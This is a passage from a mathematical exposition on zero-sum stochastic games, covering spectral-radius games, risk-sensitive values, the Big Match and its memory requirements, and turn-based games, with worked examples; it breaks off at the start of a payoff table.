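The value is 4/5 at t = 0, 0 at t = 2 and −5/11 at t = 3. At t = 2, player 2's optimal strategy is y = (1/3, 2/3), and Ay = (2/3, 4/3) = 2y. Player 1's optimal strategy is x = (2/3, 1/3), and xA = 2x.

The eigenvalue is also the value of a repeated game. Suppose the players choose a row i and a column j at every step, player 2 pays player 1 A(i, j), and the game ends as soon as i = j. If V is the value of the total payoff, each step is a matrix game with payoff A(i, j) when i = j and A(i, j) + V otherwise, and this matrix game also has value V. Subtracting V from every entry gives val[A − VI] = 0, so V = t. In the example, suppose player 2 plays (1/3, 2/3) at every step. If player 1 always picks row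 1, she expects 2/3 per step and the game lasts three steps on average, so she expects 2 in total. If she always picks row 2, she expects 4/3 per step for an average of 1.5 steps, which also gives 2.

Some pairs of stationary strategies never end this game, so Shapley's theorem does not apply directly. The game still has optimal stationary strategies, because x and y use every action and either one ends the game with probability 1.

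Gowda (2026), in *Completely mixed linear games and irreducibility concepts for Z-transformations over self-dual cones*, proves a converse for matrix games. A game is completely mixed if every optimal strategy uses every action. Among games with value 0 and no negative payoffs off the diagonal, exactly the irreducible ones are completely mixed. (Gowda states this with the signs reversed.) For the reducible matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), subtracting the eigenvalue 1 from the diagonal leaves the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). This game is not completely mixed, because always choosing the first column is optimal for player 2. Irreducibility matters only at the eigenvalue. *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* explains that games with no negative payoffs off the diagonal are completely mixed whenever their value is negative, which is the case for every t above the largest eigenvalue.

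Gowda's main theorem extends the equivalence to games whose strategies are, for example, positive semidefinite matrices with trace 1 instead of probability vectors.

### The value of A itself

Cohen and Friedland (1985) show in *The game-theoretic value and the spectral radius of a nonnegative matrix* that, for any nonnegative square matrix A, the value of the unmodified game, val[A], is at most the Perron eigenvalue ρ(A), the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of A. If A is irreducible and has more than one row, val[A] is strictly smaller.

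If player 2 plays the Perron eigenvector y, player 1 earns ρ(A)·y(i) from row i. Every y(i) is below 1, so val[A] is less than ρ(A). In the example, val[A] is 4/5 and ρ(A) is 2. For the reducible matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the value and the spectral radius both equal 1.

Cohen and Friedland also find a game whose value gives the spectral radius of a product of two matrices. For matrices C and B, player 1 chooses x to maximise the ratio xCy / xBy, and player 2 chooses y to minimise it. If the entries of B are probabilities, this ratio is the expected total payoff in a repeated game with payoffs C(i, j) that ends after the choices i and j with probability B(i, j). This repeated game is Shapley's 1953 model with a single state. They prove that if A is nonnegative and invertible, B is positive and C = A⁻¹, the value is 1/ρ(AB).

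For the matrix A above, A⁻¹ has rows (0, 1/4) and (1, 0), and the matrix game A⁻¹ has value 1/5. If every entry of B is 1/2, the repeated game lasts two steps on average, so its value is 2/5. The product AB has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (2, 2) and eigenvalues 0 and 5/2. The larger eigenvalue is the reciprocal of the repeated game's value, as expected.

### When payoffs multiply

In these games the eigenvalue belongs to the payoff matrix. It can also belong to the transitions of a stochastic game if the players care about exponential growth. The risk-sensitive average of a pair of strategies is the limit, as n grows, of

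(1/n) log E[exp(total of the first n payoffs)].

Player 1 wants this score to be high and player 2 wants it to be low. Since the exponential gives extra weight to large totals, player 1 likes risk and player 2 dislikes it. In repeated matching pennies, two players who toss fair coins get a score of log((e + 1/e)/2), about 0.434, although the average payoff is 0.

Suppose the players use stationary strategies in an irreducible game. Let W(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′, with each pair of actions weighted by exp(r(s, i, j)). From state s, the expected exponential of the total payoff over n steps is entry s of Wⁿ𝟏, where 𝟏 is the vector of ones. W has positive entries exactly where the Markov chain's transition matrix does, so it is irreducible and has a positive eigenvector v with Wv = ρv, where ρ is its Perron eigenvalue. Since 𝟏 lies between two positive multiples of v,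 Wⁿ𝟏 lies between the same multiples of ρⁿv. The score is therefore log ρ from every starting state.

With both players choosing, the operator is

F(v)(s) = val[ exp(r(s, i, j)) Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) v(s′) ].

Suppose v is positive and F(v) = ρv. The argument for the ergodic equation carries over, with products in place of sums. If player 1 uses optimal mixtures of these one-step games, then

E[exp(total of the first n payoffs) · v(state at step n+1)] ≥ ρⁿ v(starting state).

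The entries of v lie between two positive numbers, so player 1's stationary strategy guarantees her a score of log ρ against every history-dependent strategy. By the same argument, player 2's stationary strategy holds her to log ρ. Both strategies are therefore optimal, and the value of the game is log ρ. The players' optimal mixtures form a saddle point for the spectral radius of W.

### The two-state game again

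In state 1, a match pays 2 and leads to state 2, so its entry is e²v(2). A mismatch pays nothing, and its entry is (v(1) + v(2))/2. The one-step game again has one number on the diagonal and another off it, so a fair coin is optimal for both players, and F is the matrix with rows

(1/4, 1/4 + e²/2) and (1/2, 1/2).

Its Perron eigenvalue is

ρ = (3/4 + √(9/16 + e²)) / 2 ≈ 1.785,

with an eigenvector proportional to (2.570, 1). The value is log ρ ≈ 0.579, compared with 0.4 for the plain average.

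The players use the same strategies under both criteria, so the values differ only because the criteria treat randomness differently. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an expected exponential is at least the expectation of the exponent. In almost every play of this game the running average tends to 0.4, but rare plays with many matches contribute so much to the expected exponential that they determine its growth rate.

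A formula used by Akian, Gaubert and colleagues (2019), in *The operator approach to entropy games*, shows which plays these are. The logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials equals a maximum over probability vectors q:

log Σ m(k) exp(x(k)) = max over q of Σ q(k) [ x(k) − log(q(k)/m(k)) ].

The value log ρ is the largest average payoff minus relative entropy that any change in the odds at each step of the game can produce. The relative entropy measures how far the new odds are from the real ones. In the two-state game, the best odds have the players match about 81% of the time in state 1 instead of half the time, and play leaves state 2 with probability 0.72 instead of 0.5. The average payoff is then 0.734 and the relative entropy is 0.155, so log ρ is 0.579.

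A risk parameter θ > 0 controls how much luck counts. It multiplies the payoffs inside the exponential, and the score is then divided by θ. For the two-state game this gives:

| θ | Value |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.419 |
| 1 | 0.579 |
| 5 | 0.862 |

For small θ the value is about 0.4 + 0.192θ, where the coefficient 0.192 is half the long-run variance of the total payoff per step, 0.384. For very large θ the value approaches 1, the highest average payoff any possible play can give, which occurs when play alternates between a match in state 1 and an immediate return from state 2.

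The fair coin is optimal at every θ because of the symmetry. In general the optimal mixture depends on θ. In the repeated matrix game with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), player 1's optimal probability for the first row is 1/3 under the plain average. At θ = 1 the one-step game has rows (e², 1) and (1, e), and the probability drops to 1/(e + 2), or about 0.212.

### Transient states start to matter

Under the plain average, the results for irreducible games extend to unichain games because payoffs in transient states don't affect the long-run average. Those payoffs can affect the risk-sensitive score. Suppose state 1 pays 3, and at each step play stays there with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to an absorbing state that pays 0. The average payoff is 0 from both states. But play stays in state 1 for n steps with probability about 2⁻ⁿ and collects 3n if it does, so the expected exponential of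 the total payoff grows like (e³/2)ⁿ. The score is 3 − log 2, or about 2.31, from state 1 and 0 from the absorbing state. No positive eigenvector exists, even though neither player has a choice to make.

### Computing the value and the strategies

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for zero-sum stochastic games with the risk-sensitive average criterion*, assume that the game is irreducible. To check this, they compute the irreducibility coefficient, which is the smallest probability, over all pairs of states and all strategies, of getting from one state to the other within N steps, where N is the number of states. They prove that the game is irreducible exactly when this coefficient is positive. In the two-state game it is 1/2. The worst case is returning to state 1 after a match, when play must leave state 2 at the first attempt.

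They prove that a positive eigenvector exists by first finding a nonnegative eigenvector v. If v(s′) is positive and play can reach s′ from s, then v(s) must be positive too, so irreducibility implies that every entry of v is positive.

Their first algorithm starts from the vector of ones and applies F repeatedly. After n rounds, the logarithms of the smallest and the largest entry, each divided by n, enclose log ρ. The algorithm doubles n until the bounds are close enough. For the two-state game at θ = 1:

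| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.804 |
| 4 | 0.508 | 0.720 |
| 8 | 0.539 | 0.656 |
| 16 | 0.559 | 0.618 |

The bounds converge for every θ > 0, but the gap only halves when the number of rounds doubles. The growth in a single round gives tighter bounds, as the rises did in ordinary value iteration. In round 8 the two entries grow by factors of 1.757 and 1.809, whose logarithms are 0.563 and 0.593.

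A good estimate of the value does not by itself give good strategies. Chen and colleagues prove that if a vector h satisfies h ≤ v ≤ e^(θε) h for an eigenvector v, the optimal mixtures of the one-step games built on h are ε-optimal stationary strategies. Their second algorithm constructs such an h by fixing the entry of one reference state at 1 and updating the other entries a precomputed number of times. They describe it as the first algorithm for ε-optimal strategies under this criterion.

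The guarantee for this algorithm covers only small θ. Let m be the number of states, M the difference between the largest and smallest payoff, and η the smallest probability of reaching the reference state within m steps. Over m steps, an error in h can grow by a factor of e^(θmM), because the payoffs multiply, while the chance of missing the reference state shrinks it by a factor of 1 − η. The product is below 1 only if

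θ < −log(1 − η) / (mM).

In the two-state game, the best reference state is state 2, with η = 3/4, so θ must be below about 0.347. The first algorithm can therefore find the value at θ = 1, but the second is not guaranteed to.

Chen and colleagues test both algorithms on a household with a small battery, solar panels or wind turbines, and a utility whose price rises with total demand. The household's opponent represents the combined demand of all other customers. With three charge levels and θ = 0.01, well below the limit of 0.132, they compute a value of about 1.322 and strategies within 0.05 of optimal. The household buys nothing and consumes two units when its battery is full. When the battery is empty, it buys and consumes two units with probability 2/3 and one unit otherwise.

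### Minimax theorems for products of matrices

Growth rates also appear in games where players choose matrices directly. Suppose player 2 chooses a nonnegative matrix A from one set to make the spectral radius ρ(AB) small, and player 1 chooses B from another set to make it large. The order of choice can matter. In an example from Kozyakin (2016), *Minimax theorem for the spectral radius of the product of non-negative matrices*, both sets consist of the two diagonal matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then ρ(AB) is 1 if the players choose the same matrix and 0 otherwise, so whoever chooses second wins, as in matching pennies without randomising.

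The order stops mattering if the players can choose each row separately from a list for that row. In Kozyakin's example, both sets would then also contain the zero matrix, and player 2 would always choose it. Eugene Asarin conjectured the general result after analyzing such games. Computer experiments supported it, but proving it took a long time because ρ(AB) lacks the convexity that standard minimax theorems require. *Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games* (2015) contains the first proof, and Kozyakin's paper extends it to other sets of matrices.

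The proof uses a Perron eigenvector in place of convexity. Assume that all matrix entries are positive. Let B\* be the best matrix for player 1 when player 2 replies optimally, and let A\* be player 2's best reply to B\*. Let ρ be the spectral radius of A\*B\*, let v be the positive eigenvector of A\*B\*, and let w = B\*v, so that A\*w = ρv.

1. Every A that player 2 could choose satisfies Aw ≥ ρv. If one row of some A gave less, he could put that row into A\* and make the spectral radius smaller than ρ, although A\* was his best reply.
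2. Every B that player 1 could choose satisfies Bv ≤ w. If one row of some B gave more, she could put it into B\*. By the first step, the spectral radius would then exceed ρ against every A, although B\* was her best choice.

It follows that AB\*v ≥ ρv for every A and A\*Bv ≤ ρv for every B. For positive matrices, this implies that ρ(AB\*) is at least ρ and ρ(A\*B) is at most ρ, so (A\*, B\*) is a saddle point. A limiting argument extends this to matrices with zero entries. Both inequalities still hold when the matrices are averaged, so letting the players use weighted averages of their matrices doesn't change the value.

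Choosing each row separately means choosing an action separately in each state, so the saddle point is a pair of pure stationary strategies. In an entropy game, Despot tries to reduce the number of paths open to a third party, People, and Tribune tries to increase it. Akian and colleagues give an example with three Despot states. Under optimal play, People can go from state 2 to state 2 or 3, and from state 3 only to state 2. The number of paths from state 2 follows the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, so its growth factor per turn approaches (1 + √5)/2, the Perron eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). From state 1, Despot can limit People to a single path forever, so the growth factor is 1. Stationary strategies are optimal from all three states, although the value depends on the starting state.

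If the players choose whole matrices at every step, a finite vector may no longer be enough to describe the game. *The competitive spectral radius of families of nonexpansive mappings* (2024) studies a more general version, in which the players repeatedly choose maps that never increase distances, and one player wants the resulting sequence of points to move away as fast as possible. The Shapley operator of this game acts on functions defined on the whole space, and the growth rate solves an eigenvalue problem for that operator.

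## The Big Match, where stationary play fails

Gillette's 1957 paper on endless games also contains a small game in which stationary strategies are useless to one player. At each step, player 1 stops or continues, and player 2 picks L or R.

| | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | pays 1 now and at every later step | pays 0 now and at every later step |
| Player 1 continues | pays 0; play again | pays 1; play again |

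Blackwell and Ferguson solved the Big Match in 1968. The game has an initial state and two absorbing states, a winning one that pays player 1 one unit at every step and a losing one that pays nothing. In the initial state, player 1 guesses player 2's action, choosing to continue as a guess of R or stop as a guess of L, and earns 1 if she is correct. Her first guess of L moves the game permanently to the winning state if it is correct and to the losing state if it is wrong.

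### The discounted value is always 1/2

If v is the discounted value of the initial state, the one-step game has the rows

stop: (1, 0)

continue: ((1−λ)v, λ + (1−λ)v).

With v = 1/2, the second row is ((1−λ)/2, (1+λ)/2). A fair coin for player 2 then gives 1/2 against either row. If player 1 stops with probability x, she gets x + (1−x)(1−λ)/2 against L and (1−x)(1+λ)/2 against R. These are equal when

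x = λ/(1+λ),

and both are then 1/2. So the value is 1/2 for every λ. Player 1 stops with probability 1/11 at λ = 0.1 and 1/101 at λ = 0.01.

A game of known length also has value 1/2. With m steps left, including the current one, the same calculation gives a stopping probability of 1/(m+1), so player 1's optimal strategy in this game is Markov.

### Under the average payoff, stationary play guarantees nothing

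Player 2 can still toss a fair coin at every step, which holds player 1 to an expected payoff of exactly 1/2 per step whatever she does. He can't do better, and *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* gives a short proof. For any strategy of his, let q(t) be the probability that he plays L at step t if player 1 has always continued. If q(t) never exceeds 1/2, she continues for ever and expects at least 1/2 at every step. Otherwise she stops at the first step where q(t) exceeds 1/2, and expects more than 1/2 at every step from then on.

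That reply requires her to know his strategy. Suppose instead that she stops with a fixed probability p at every stage. If p = 0, player 2 can hold her to 0 by always playing L. If p > 0, he can do so by always playing R, because she eventually stops and enters the losing state. So every stationary strategy guarantees her only 0, although the value of the game is 1/2.

Letting player 1's stopping probability p(t) vary with the step number t doesn't help. If the p(t) add up to infinity, player 2 can always play R, and she is certain to stop and earn 0 in the long run. If their sum is finite, he can play R until the remaining p(t) add up to less than ε, and L from then on. She then earns 1 in the long run only if she stops after the switch, which happens with probability below ε.

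### Where the vanishing-discount proof breaks

The vanishing-discount proof takes the limit of the discounted-optimal strategies as λ goes to 0. In the Big Match, these limits are "never stop" for player 1 and a fair coin for player 2. The fair coin is optimal under the average payoff, but never stopping is not, because it earns 0 against a player 2 who always plays L.

The proof fails here because discounted payoffs do not converge to the average payoff of the limit strategies. If player 2 plays L at every step, player 1's discounted-optimal strategy earns 1/2 for every λ, but its limit as λ → 0 earns 0. The discounted-optimal strategy stops with probability about λ at each step, so play continues for about 1/λ steps, and about half of the discount weight falls before the stop and half after. The limit strategy never stops. This failure cannot happen when the limit chain has only one invariant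 distribution, but here each of the three states is absorbing if player 1 never stops, so the chain has more than one.

The players also hold disjoint dominions. Player 1 can keep play in the winning state, since nobody can leave it, and player 2 can keep play in the initial and losing states by always playing R. The ergodic equation has no solution because the value depends on the starting state, being 1/2 from the initial state, 1 from the winning state and 0 from the losing state. That alone doesn't rule out stationary optimal strategies. Stationary play fails in the Big Match because player 1 has to decide how fast to leave the initial state, and no fixed probability of leaving at each stage is optimal.

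### A wrong guess about λ

This is easiest to see when player 1 is wrong about the discount rate. Suppose the true rate is λ but she uses the optimal strategy for the rate μ. Solving for her discounted payoffs gives

μ/(λ+μ) against L at every step, and λ/(λ+μ) against R at every step.

She is guaranteed only the smaller of the two payoffs. If she plans for μ = 0.01 and the true discount rate λ is 0.001, her guarantee drops from 1/2 to 1/11. As λ goes to 0 with μ fixed, it drops to 0, which is also what a stationary strategy guarantees her under the average payoff.

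*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* generalizes this to imprecise time preferences. It treats two discounting schemes as close if they assign nearly the same present value to any unit of payoff, however it is spread over the steps. By that measure, discount rates of 0.01 and 0.001 are close, as are the schemes of any two very patient players. When the scheme is known exactly, a player has an optimal Markov strategy in every finite zero-sum game. To do nearly as well under all schemes close to it, a player may need to remember the past, and the Big Match is the standard example. In irreducible games, Markov strategies are enough to do nearly as well under all these schemes.

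### The Blackwell-Ferguson strategy

Let k be the number of times player 2 has played R so far minus the number of times he has played L. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy has a parameter N, a whole number, and stops with probability

1/(N + k + 1)².

If player 2 has mostly played R, player 1 has been earning well and rarely risks stopping. If he has mostly played L, she has earned little, but he is likely to be playing L when she stops, so she is more likely to stop. At k = −N she stops for certain.

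The strategy guarantees her an average of c(N) = N/(2(N+1)). Renault gives the following full proof. Only the histories in which she has always continued matter, so we may assume that player 2 follows a fixed sequence of L's and R's. The game's score is 1/2 while it is running, 1 once she has stopped against L, and 0 once she has stopped against R. We claim that the expected score is at least c(N) after any number of steps.

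After one step, her strategy continues as the same strategy with N+1 in place of N if he played R, and with N−1 if he played L. By induction on the number of steps, the expected score is therefore at least

(1 − 1/(N+1)²) · c(N+1) if his first action is R,

1/(N+1)² + (1 − 1/(N+1)²) · c(N−1) if it is L.

Both expressions equal c(N) because of the square in the stopping probability, so player 2 gains nothing by choosing one action over the other.

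It remains to replace the score of 1/2 with what she earns while the game is running, which is 1 for every R. Since k never falls below −N, at least (t−N)/2 of the first t actions are R's. Her total is therefore never more than N/2 short of t/2. Over n steps, she expects an average of at least

N/(2(N+1)) − N/(2n).

For N = 9 the guarantee in the long run is 0.45, and for N = 99 it is 0.495. These are player 1's long-run averages for N = 9 against some simple opponents:

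| Player 2's sequence | What happens | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|
| L at every step | she stops by step 10, against L | 1 |
| R at every step | she never stops with probability 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a million R's, then L for ever | she probably continues through the R's, and then stops against L | about 0.9 |
| R and L in turn | she stops sooner or later, against L with probability 0.45 | 0.45 |

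In the third case, player 2 tries to keep player 1 from ever stopping, which is how he beat the Markov strategies. This fails because her stopping probability rises again every time he plays L.

### No exact equilibrium

Player 1 can guarantee a payoff as close to 1/2 as she likes, but not 1/2 itself. Suppose some strategy did guarantee 1/2, and let p be the probability that it stops at the first step. If Player 2 plays R at that step, Player 1 gets 0 with probability p, and otherwise he can hold her to nearly 1/2 or less in the rest of the game. So p must be 0. The first step then doesn't affect the average, so her strategy must still guarantee 1/2 from the second step on, whichever action he took. By the same argument at each later step, she never stops after any history, and he can then hold her to 0 by always playing L.

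The Big Match therefore has no exact Nash equilibrium under the average payoff, but it has approximate ones. If player 1 uses the Blackwell-Ferguson strategy and player 2 tosses his coin, player 1 can't gain by deviating and player 2 can gain at most 1/(2(N+1)).

In *Improving strategies in stochastic games*, Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze connect the lack of an optimal strategy to the failure of stationary ones. They call a strategy improving if, after some history, it guarantees more than it did at the start. An optimal strategy can't be improving, because nothing guarantees more than the value. They prove that any strategy that isn't improving can be matched up to ε by a stationary strategy, and exactly by a Markov strategy, in the sense that these guarantee at least as much. So if stationary strategies fall well short of the value in some game, the player has no optimal strategy, and all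 of her nearly optimal strategies are improving. For example, the Blackwell-Ferguson strategy with N = 9 guarantees 0.45 at the start and 0.4545 after player 2 has played R once.

### Every finite game has a value

Kohlberg extended Blackwell and Ferguson's result in 1974 to all games in which every state but one is absorbing. *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) proves that for every finite zero-sum stochastic game and every ε > 0, each player has a strategy that is ε-optimal for the average payoff and also in every sufficiently long finite game.

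The idea is to play at each step as if the game were discounted, using the stationary optimal strategy for a rate λ that changes with experience. If player 1 has recently earned more than the discounted value of the current state, she lowers λ and plays more patiently. If she has earned less, she raises λ and pays more attention to immediate payoffs. For this to work, the discounted value must not change too much as λ changes. Bewley and Kohlberg had shown in 1976 that for small λ it is a convergent series in fractional powers of λ, which bounds its total variation. Mertens and Neyman then choose the rule for updating λ so that the discounted value of the current state, less a small correction, never falls in expectation. The Blackwell-Ferguson strategy has the same form. As long as k > −N, its stopping probability is λ/(1+λ) for

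λ = 1/((N+k)(N+k+2)),

so a run of good payoffs, which raises k, makes player 1 more patient.

### Averages taken over other steps

The payoff that such a strategy guarantees depends on how we average the payoffs. An ordinary long-run average counts every step from the beginning, but we could instead average over longer and longer windows that start later and later. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* studies all the ways of averaging for which shifting the payoffs by one step leaves the average unchanged.

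Player 2's coin flips limit player 1 to 1/2 under all these averaging methods, but she may no longer be able to guarantee more than 0. Suppose he draws his sequence at random, playing L with a tiny probability p at each step. Her chance of catching him playing L is at most p, because she doesn't know the next draw. An infinite random sequence contains runs of L's of every length, so an average taken only over those runs is 0 for as long as the game continues. Neyman constructs a single averaging method under which player 2 can hold every strategy of hers to nearly 0, so the Big Match has no value under that method.

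Stationary strategies don't have this weakness. The paper proves that if both players have stationary strategies that are optimal for the ordinary average, these strategies remain optimal for every average of this kind.

### Between stationary strategies and full memory

The Big Match is an extreme case. In some other games, stationary strategies can guarantee payoffs as close to the value as we like, but not the value itself. *Stationary Strategies in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 2001) includes an example with a state in which player 1 picks T or B. T gives her 1 against L and 0 against R. B gives her 0 against L, but against R it gives her 1 and moves play to an absorbing state that gives her 1 forever. The value is 1. Playing B with a small probability p at every step guarantees 1 − p, but always playing T guarantees only 0, since player 2 can always play R.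 Playing B with probability 1/n at step n is optimal. If player 2 plays R in a share of the steps that does not tend to 0, play is certain to reach the absorbing state.

The same paper describes a four-state game in which the step number makes much more difference:

| State | Player 1 picks | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | pays 1; stay | pays 0; stay |
| 1 | B | pays 1; go to state 2 | pays 1; go to state 4 |
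| 2 | T | pays 1; go to state 1 | pays 0; stay |
| 2 | B | pays 0; go to state 3 | pays 1; go to state 4 |

State 3 gives a payoff of 0 forever, and state 4 gives a payoff of 1 forever. No stationary strategy of player 1 guarantees her more than 0 from state 1 or 2. If she never plays B in one of these states, player 2 can bring play to that state and then always play R. If she plays B with positive probability in both, he always plays L, and eventually she plays B in state 2 and play moves to state 3.

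The value from both states is nevertheless 1. Let player 1 play T at step n with probability equal to the K-th root of n/(n+1), so that she plays B with probability roughly 1/(Kn). If player 2 always plays L, play reaches state 2 at about step n with probability of order 1/(Kn), and she then plays B there with a probability of the same order. The product is of order 1/(Kn)², and its sum over all n is small when K is large. If he plays R in a fixed share of the steps, the relevant probabilities are of order 1/(Kn) and their sum is infinite, so she is certain to reach state 4. With large K, she therefore guarantees nearly 1 with a strategy that depends only on the step number.

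### How much memory the Big Match requires

In the Big Match a clock isn't enough, and neither is a fixed amount of memory that player 2 can observe.

| What player 1's strategy may depend on | Average she can guarantee |
|---|---|
| the last m steps, for a fixed m | 0 |
| a finite memory, without the step number | 0 |
| a finite memory that player 2 can see, and the step number | 0 |
| a finite memory that player 2 can't see, and the step number | as close to 1/2 as she likes |
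| a visible memory that grows like log n over n steps | as close to 1/2 as she likes |

Remembering the last m steps doesn't help a player guarantee more in any zero-sum stochastic game. Flesch and colleagues start their proof with pure strategies. If player 1 doesn't randomise, player 2 can predict each of her actions, however much she remembers, so she might as well announce it before he moves. A 1969 theorem of Liggett and Lippman shows that she has a pure stationary optimal strategy in the game with announced actions, so no pure strategy guarantees more than the best pure stationary one. The same holds if she may use only a finite list of mixed actions, because we can treat each mixture as a single action in a new game. A strategy that looks back m steps can prescribe only finitely many mixtures, so some stationary strategy guarantees at least as much.

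A finite memory can be more flexible than this, because its state may summarise events from long ago and the player may update it at random. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, show that finite memory is still worthless in the Big Match if player 2 can see the current memory state, even when player 1 also uses a clock. The proof extends the argument against Markov strategies. Suppose the memory has M states, and player 2 initially plans to always play R.

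1. If player 1 still expects at least δ at some late step, there is a memory state in which the game is still running at that step with probability at least δ/(3M).
2. She can't often stop in such memory states, because the probabilities of stopping at different steps add up to at most 1. From some step on, player 2 can therefore play L in them with almost no risk that she stops at that moment.
3. He revises his plan accordingly and starts again. Wherever her payoff was still high, the revision adds a memory state in which he plays L.

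Because there are only M memory states, at most M + 1 of his successive plans give her a payoff of δ or more at any given late step. If he picks at random from a large number of these plans before the game, her expected payoff at every late step is only a little above δ.

According to its abstract, *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* settles a long-open question by showing that a clock and a finite memory, each worthless alone, are not worthless together. The 2025 paper, by the same three authors, notes that strategies combining the two rely on keeping the memory state hidden. A similar result holds for every game with a single non-absorbing state, but nobody knows whether finite memory is enough in all stochastic games.

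Hansen and colleagues' main theorem is that, for every ε, every finite zero-sum stochastic game has ε-optimal strategies with visible memory that, with probability close to 1, use at most about log n memory states in the first n steps. Mertens and Neyman's strategy needs a number of states proportional to n, because it keeps a running score that can grow by a constant amount per step. The new strategy records the score only roughly, on a scale where each mark is 1 + ε/9 times the one before. If the exact score should rise by d and the next mark is a distance D away, the player moves up a mark with probability d/D. The expected change is then correct, and a score of order n needs only about log n marks. The updating has to be random, because with a deterministic rule that ignores the step number, player 1 needs a number of memory states proportional to n in the Big Match.

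### Against an opponent who can't adapt

All of these guarantees hold against an opponent who may use any strategy. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, ask how simple player 1's strategy can be if player 2 must use a stationary one. The question comes from robust Markov decision processes, in which a single decision-maker doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly and plans for the worst case. The worst-case probabilities don't change over time, so they act like a stationary opponent.

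In the Big Match, player 1 can toss a fair coin at the first step to decide whether to stop, and continue forever if she doesn't. If her opponent plays L with probability q at every step, she expects q from stopping and 1 − q per step from continuing, so she expects 1/2 overall for any q. An opponent whose choices can depend on the step number defeats this strategy by playing R at the first step and L forever after.

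Adding one column makes even this restricted problem harder. Suppose player 2 can also pass, which gives a payoff of 1/2 and keeps the game going even if player 1 chooses to stop. Player 1 can toss a coin at every step, try to stop on heads, and continue forever after the first tails. This strategy is still nearly optimal against every stationary opponent if the players are patient enough, and it needs a memory of two states, "still tossing" and "finished". No Markov strategy does as well, because the number of attempts to stop has to follow a distribution close to the one in which n attempts have probability 1/2^(n+1). A Markov strategy decides independently at each step, so its number of attempts can't come close enough to that distribution.

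Grand-Clément and Vieille extend the two-state strategy to every game with one non-absorbing state in which play can end if and only if player 1 picks from a certain set of rows and player 2 picks from a certain set of columns. The strategy can fail outside this class. They give a game with value 1/2 in which any strategy for player 1 that ignores player 2's past actions guarantees at most 1/3, even against stationary opponents.

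### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Uncertain transitions cause a further problem when two players each plan for their own worst case. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 one unit per step in the initial state. At each step, the probability of moving to an absorbing state with payoff 0 is known only to lie between 0 and 0.1. Player 1 plans for 0.1, which gives her a long-run average of 0. Player 2 plans for 0, which gives him an average of −1. These worst-case payoffs don't add up to zero, although every payment goes from one player to the other. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, and the minimax argument doesn't apply even with discounting.

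Discounted games of this kind still have stationary equilibria, but under the average payoff they may not. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) gives a two-player zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no stationary equilibrium. The cause is again a jump in the average payoff. When a player changes strategy slightly, the worst-case transitions can send play into a different set of recurrent states.

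The jump disappears when the game is irreducible. Roch and Wang assume that every pair of pure stationary strategies gives an irreducible chain under all the transition probabilities that the players consider possible, and that the set of these probabilities is closed, bounded and convex. Each player's worst-case average payoff is then the same from every starting state, and a stationary strategy is a best reply exactly when it solves a worst-case version of the ergodic equation. The solutions form a convex set that varies continuously enough with the other players' strategies for a fixed-point theorem to give a stationary equilibrium. The proof works for any number of players and any payoffs. Roch and Wang also prove existence for weakly communicating games, a wider class that allows several recurrent classes, and show that equilibria of the discounted game with a small λ approximate those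 of the average-payoff game.

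## Games in which the players move one at a time

In the Big Match, player 1 has to act without knowing player 2's current action. If he moved first and she could see his action, she would stop after L and continue after R, earning 1 every time. This rule is stationary because the state can include the action he has just picked.

A stochastic game has perfect information, or is turn-based, if at most one player has a choice in each state. According to *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026), the Big Match led Gillette to introduce such games, and he claimed that both players always have optimal memoryless strategies. Liggett and Lippman proved this in 1969. The result holds under the average payoff even if the game has many absorbing states.

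### One pair of strategies for every small λ

For a fixed λ, Shapley's theorem gives optimal stationary strategies. In a state where only player 1 chooses, the one-step game has a single column, so she can play the best row with probability 1. Player 2 can do the same with the columns in his states. So for every λ, both players have optimal pure stationary strategies.

A game has only finitely many such pairs. To check whether a pair (σ, τ) is optimal at a given λ, we compare its discounted payoffs with those of (σ′, τ) and (σ, τ′) for all pure stationary alternatives σ′ and τ′. As in the one-player case, these payoffs are quotients of polynomials in λ, so none of the comparisons changes its outcome below some threshold λ₀. A pair that is optimal at one λ below λ₀ is therefore optimal at all of them, so for all stationary σ′ and τ′

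disc(σ′, τ) ≤ disc(σ, τ) ≤ disc(σ, τ′) whenever λ < λ₀.

If both strategies stay fixed as λ goes to 0, the discounted payoff tends to the average payoff, even if the chain has several recurrent classes. The same inequalities therefore hold for the average payoff. Since every stationary strategy has a stationary best reply, σ and τ are optimal against all strategies.

The vanishing-discount proof fails in the Big Match because player 1's optimal strategy changes with λ. In a turn-based game, the players can use the same optimal strategies for every λ below λ₀, so the proof doesn't fail for this reason.

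A strategy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for all small λ. When the players move simultaneously, a player may not have such a strategy, but Vrieze notes that any Blackwell optimal strategy is also optimal for the average payoff. The fair coin in the two-state game is optimal in both senses.

### A three-state game

In the following game, player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2.

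| State | Action | Payoff to player 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | go | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | back | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | exit | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 3 |

Play can end up for good in state 1 or in state 3, so the game is not unichain. The players also have disjoint dominions, since player 2 can keep play in states 1 and 2 and nobody can leave state 3. Each player has two pure stationary strategies, which give these payoffs:

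| Strategies | Discounted, from state 1 | Discounted, from state 2 | Average, from states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
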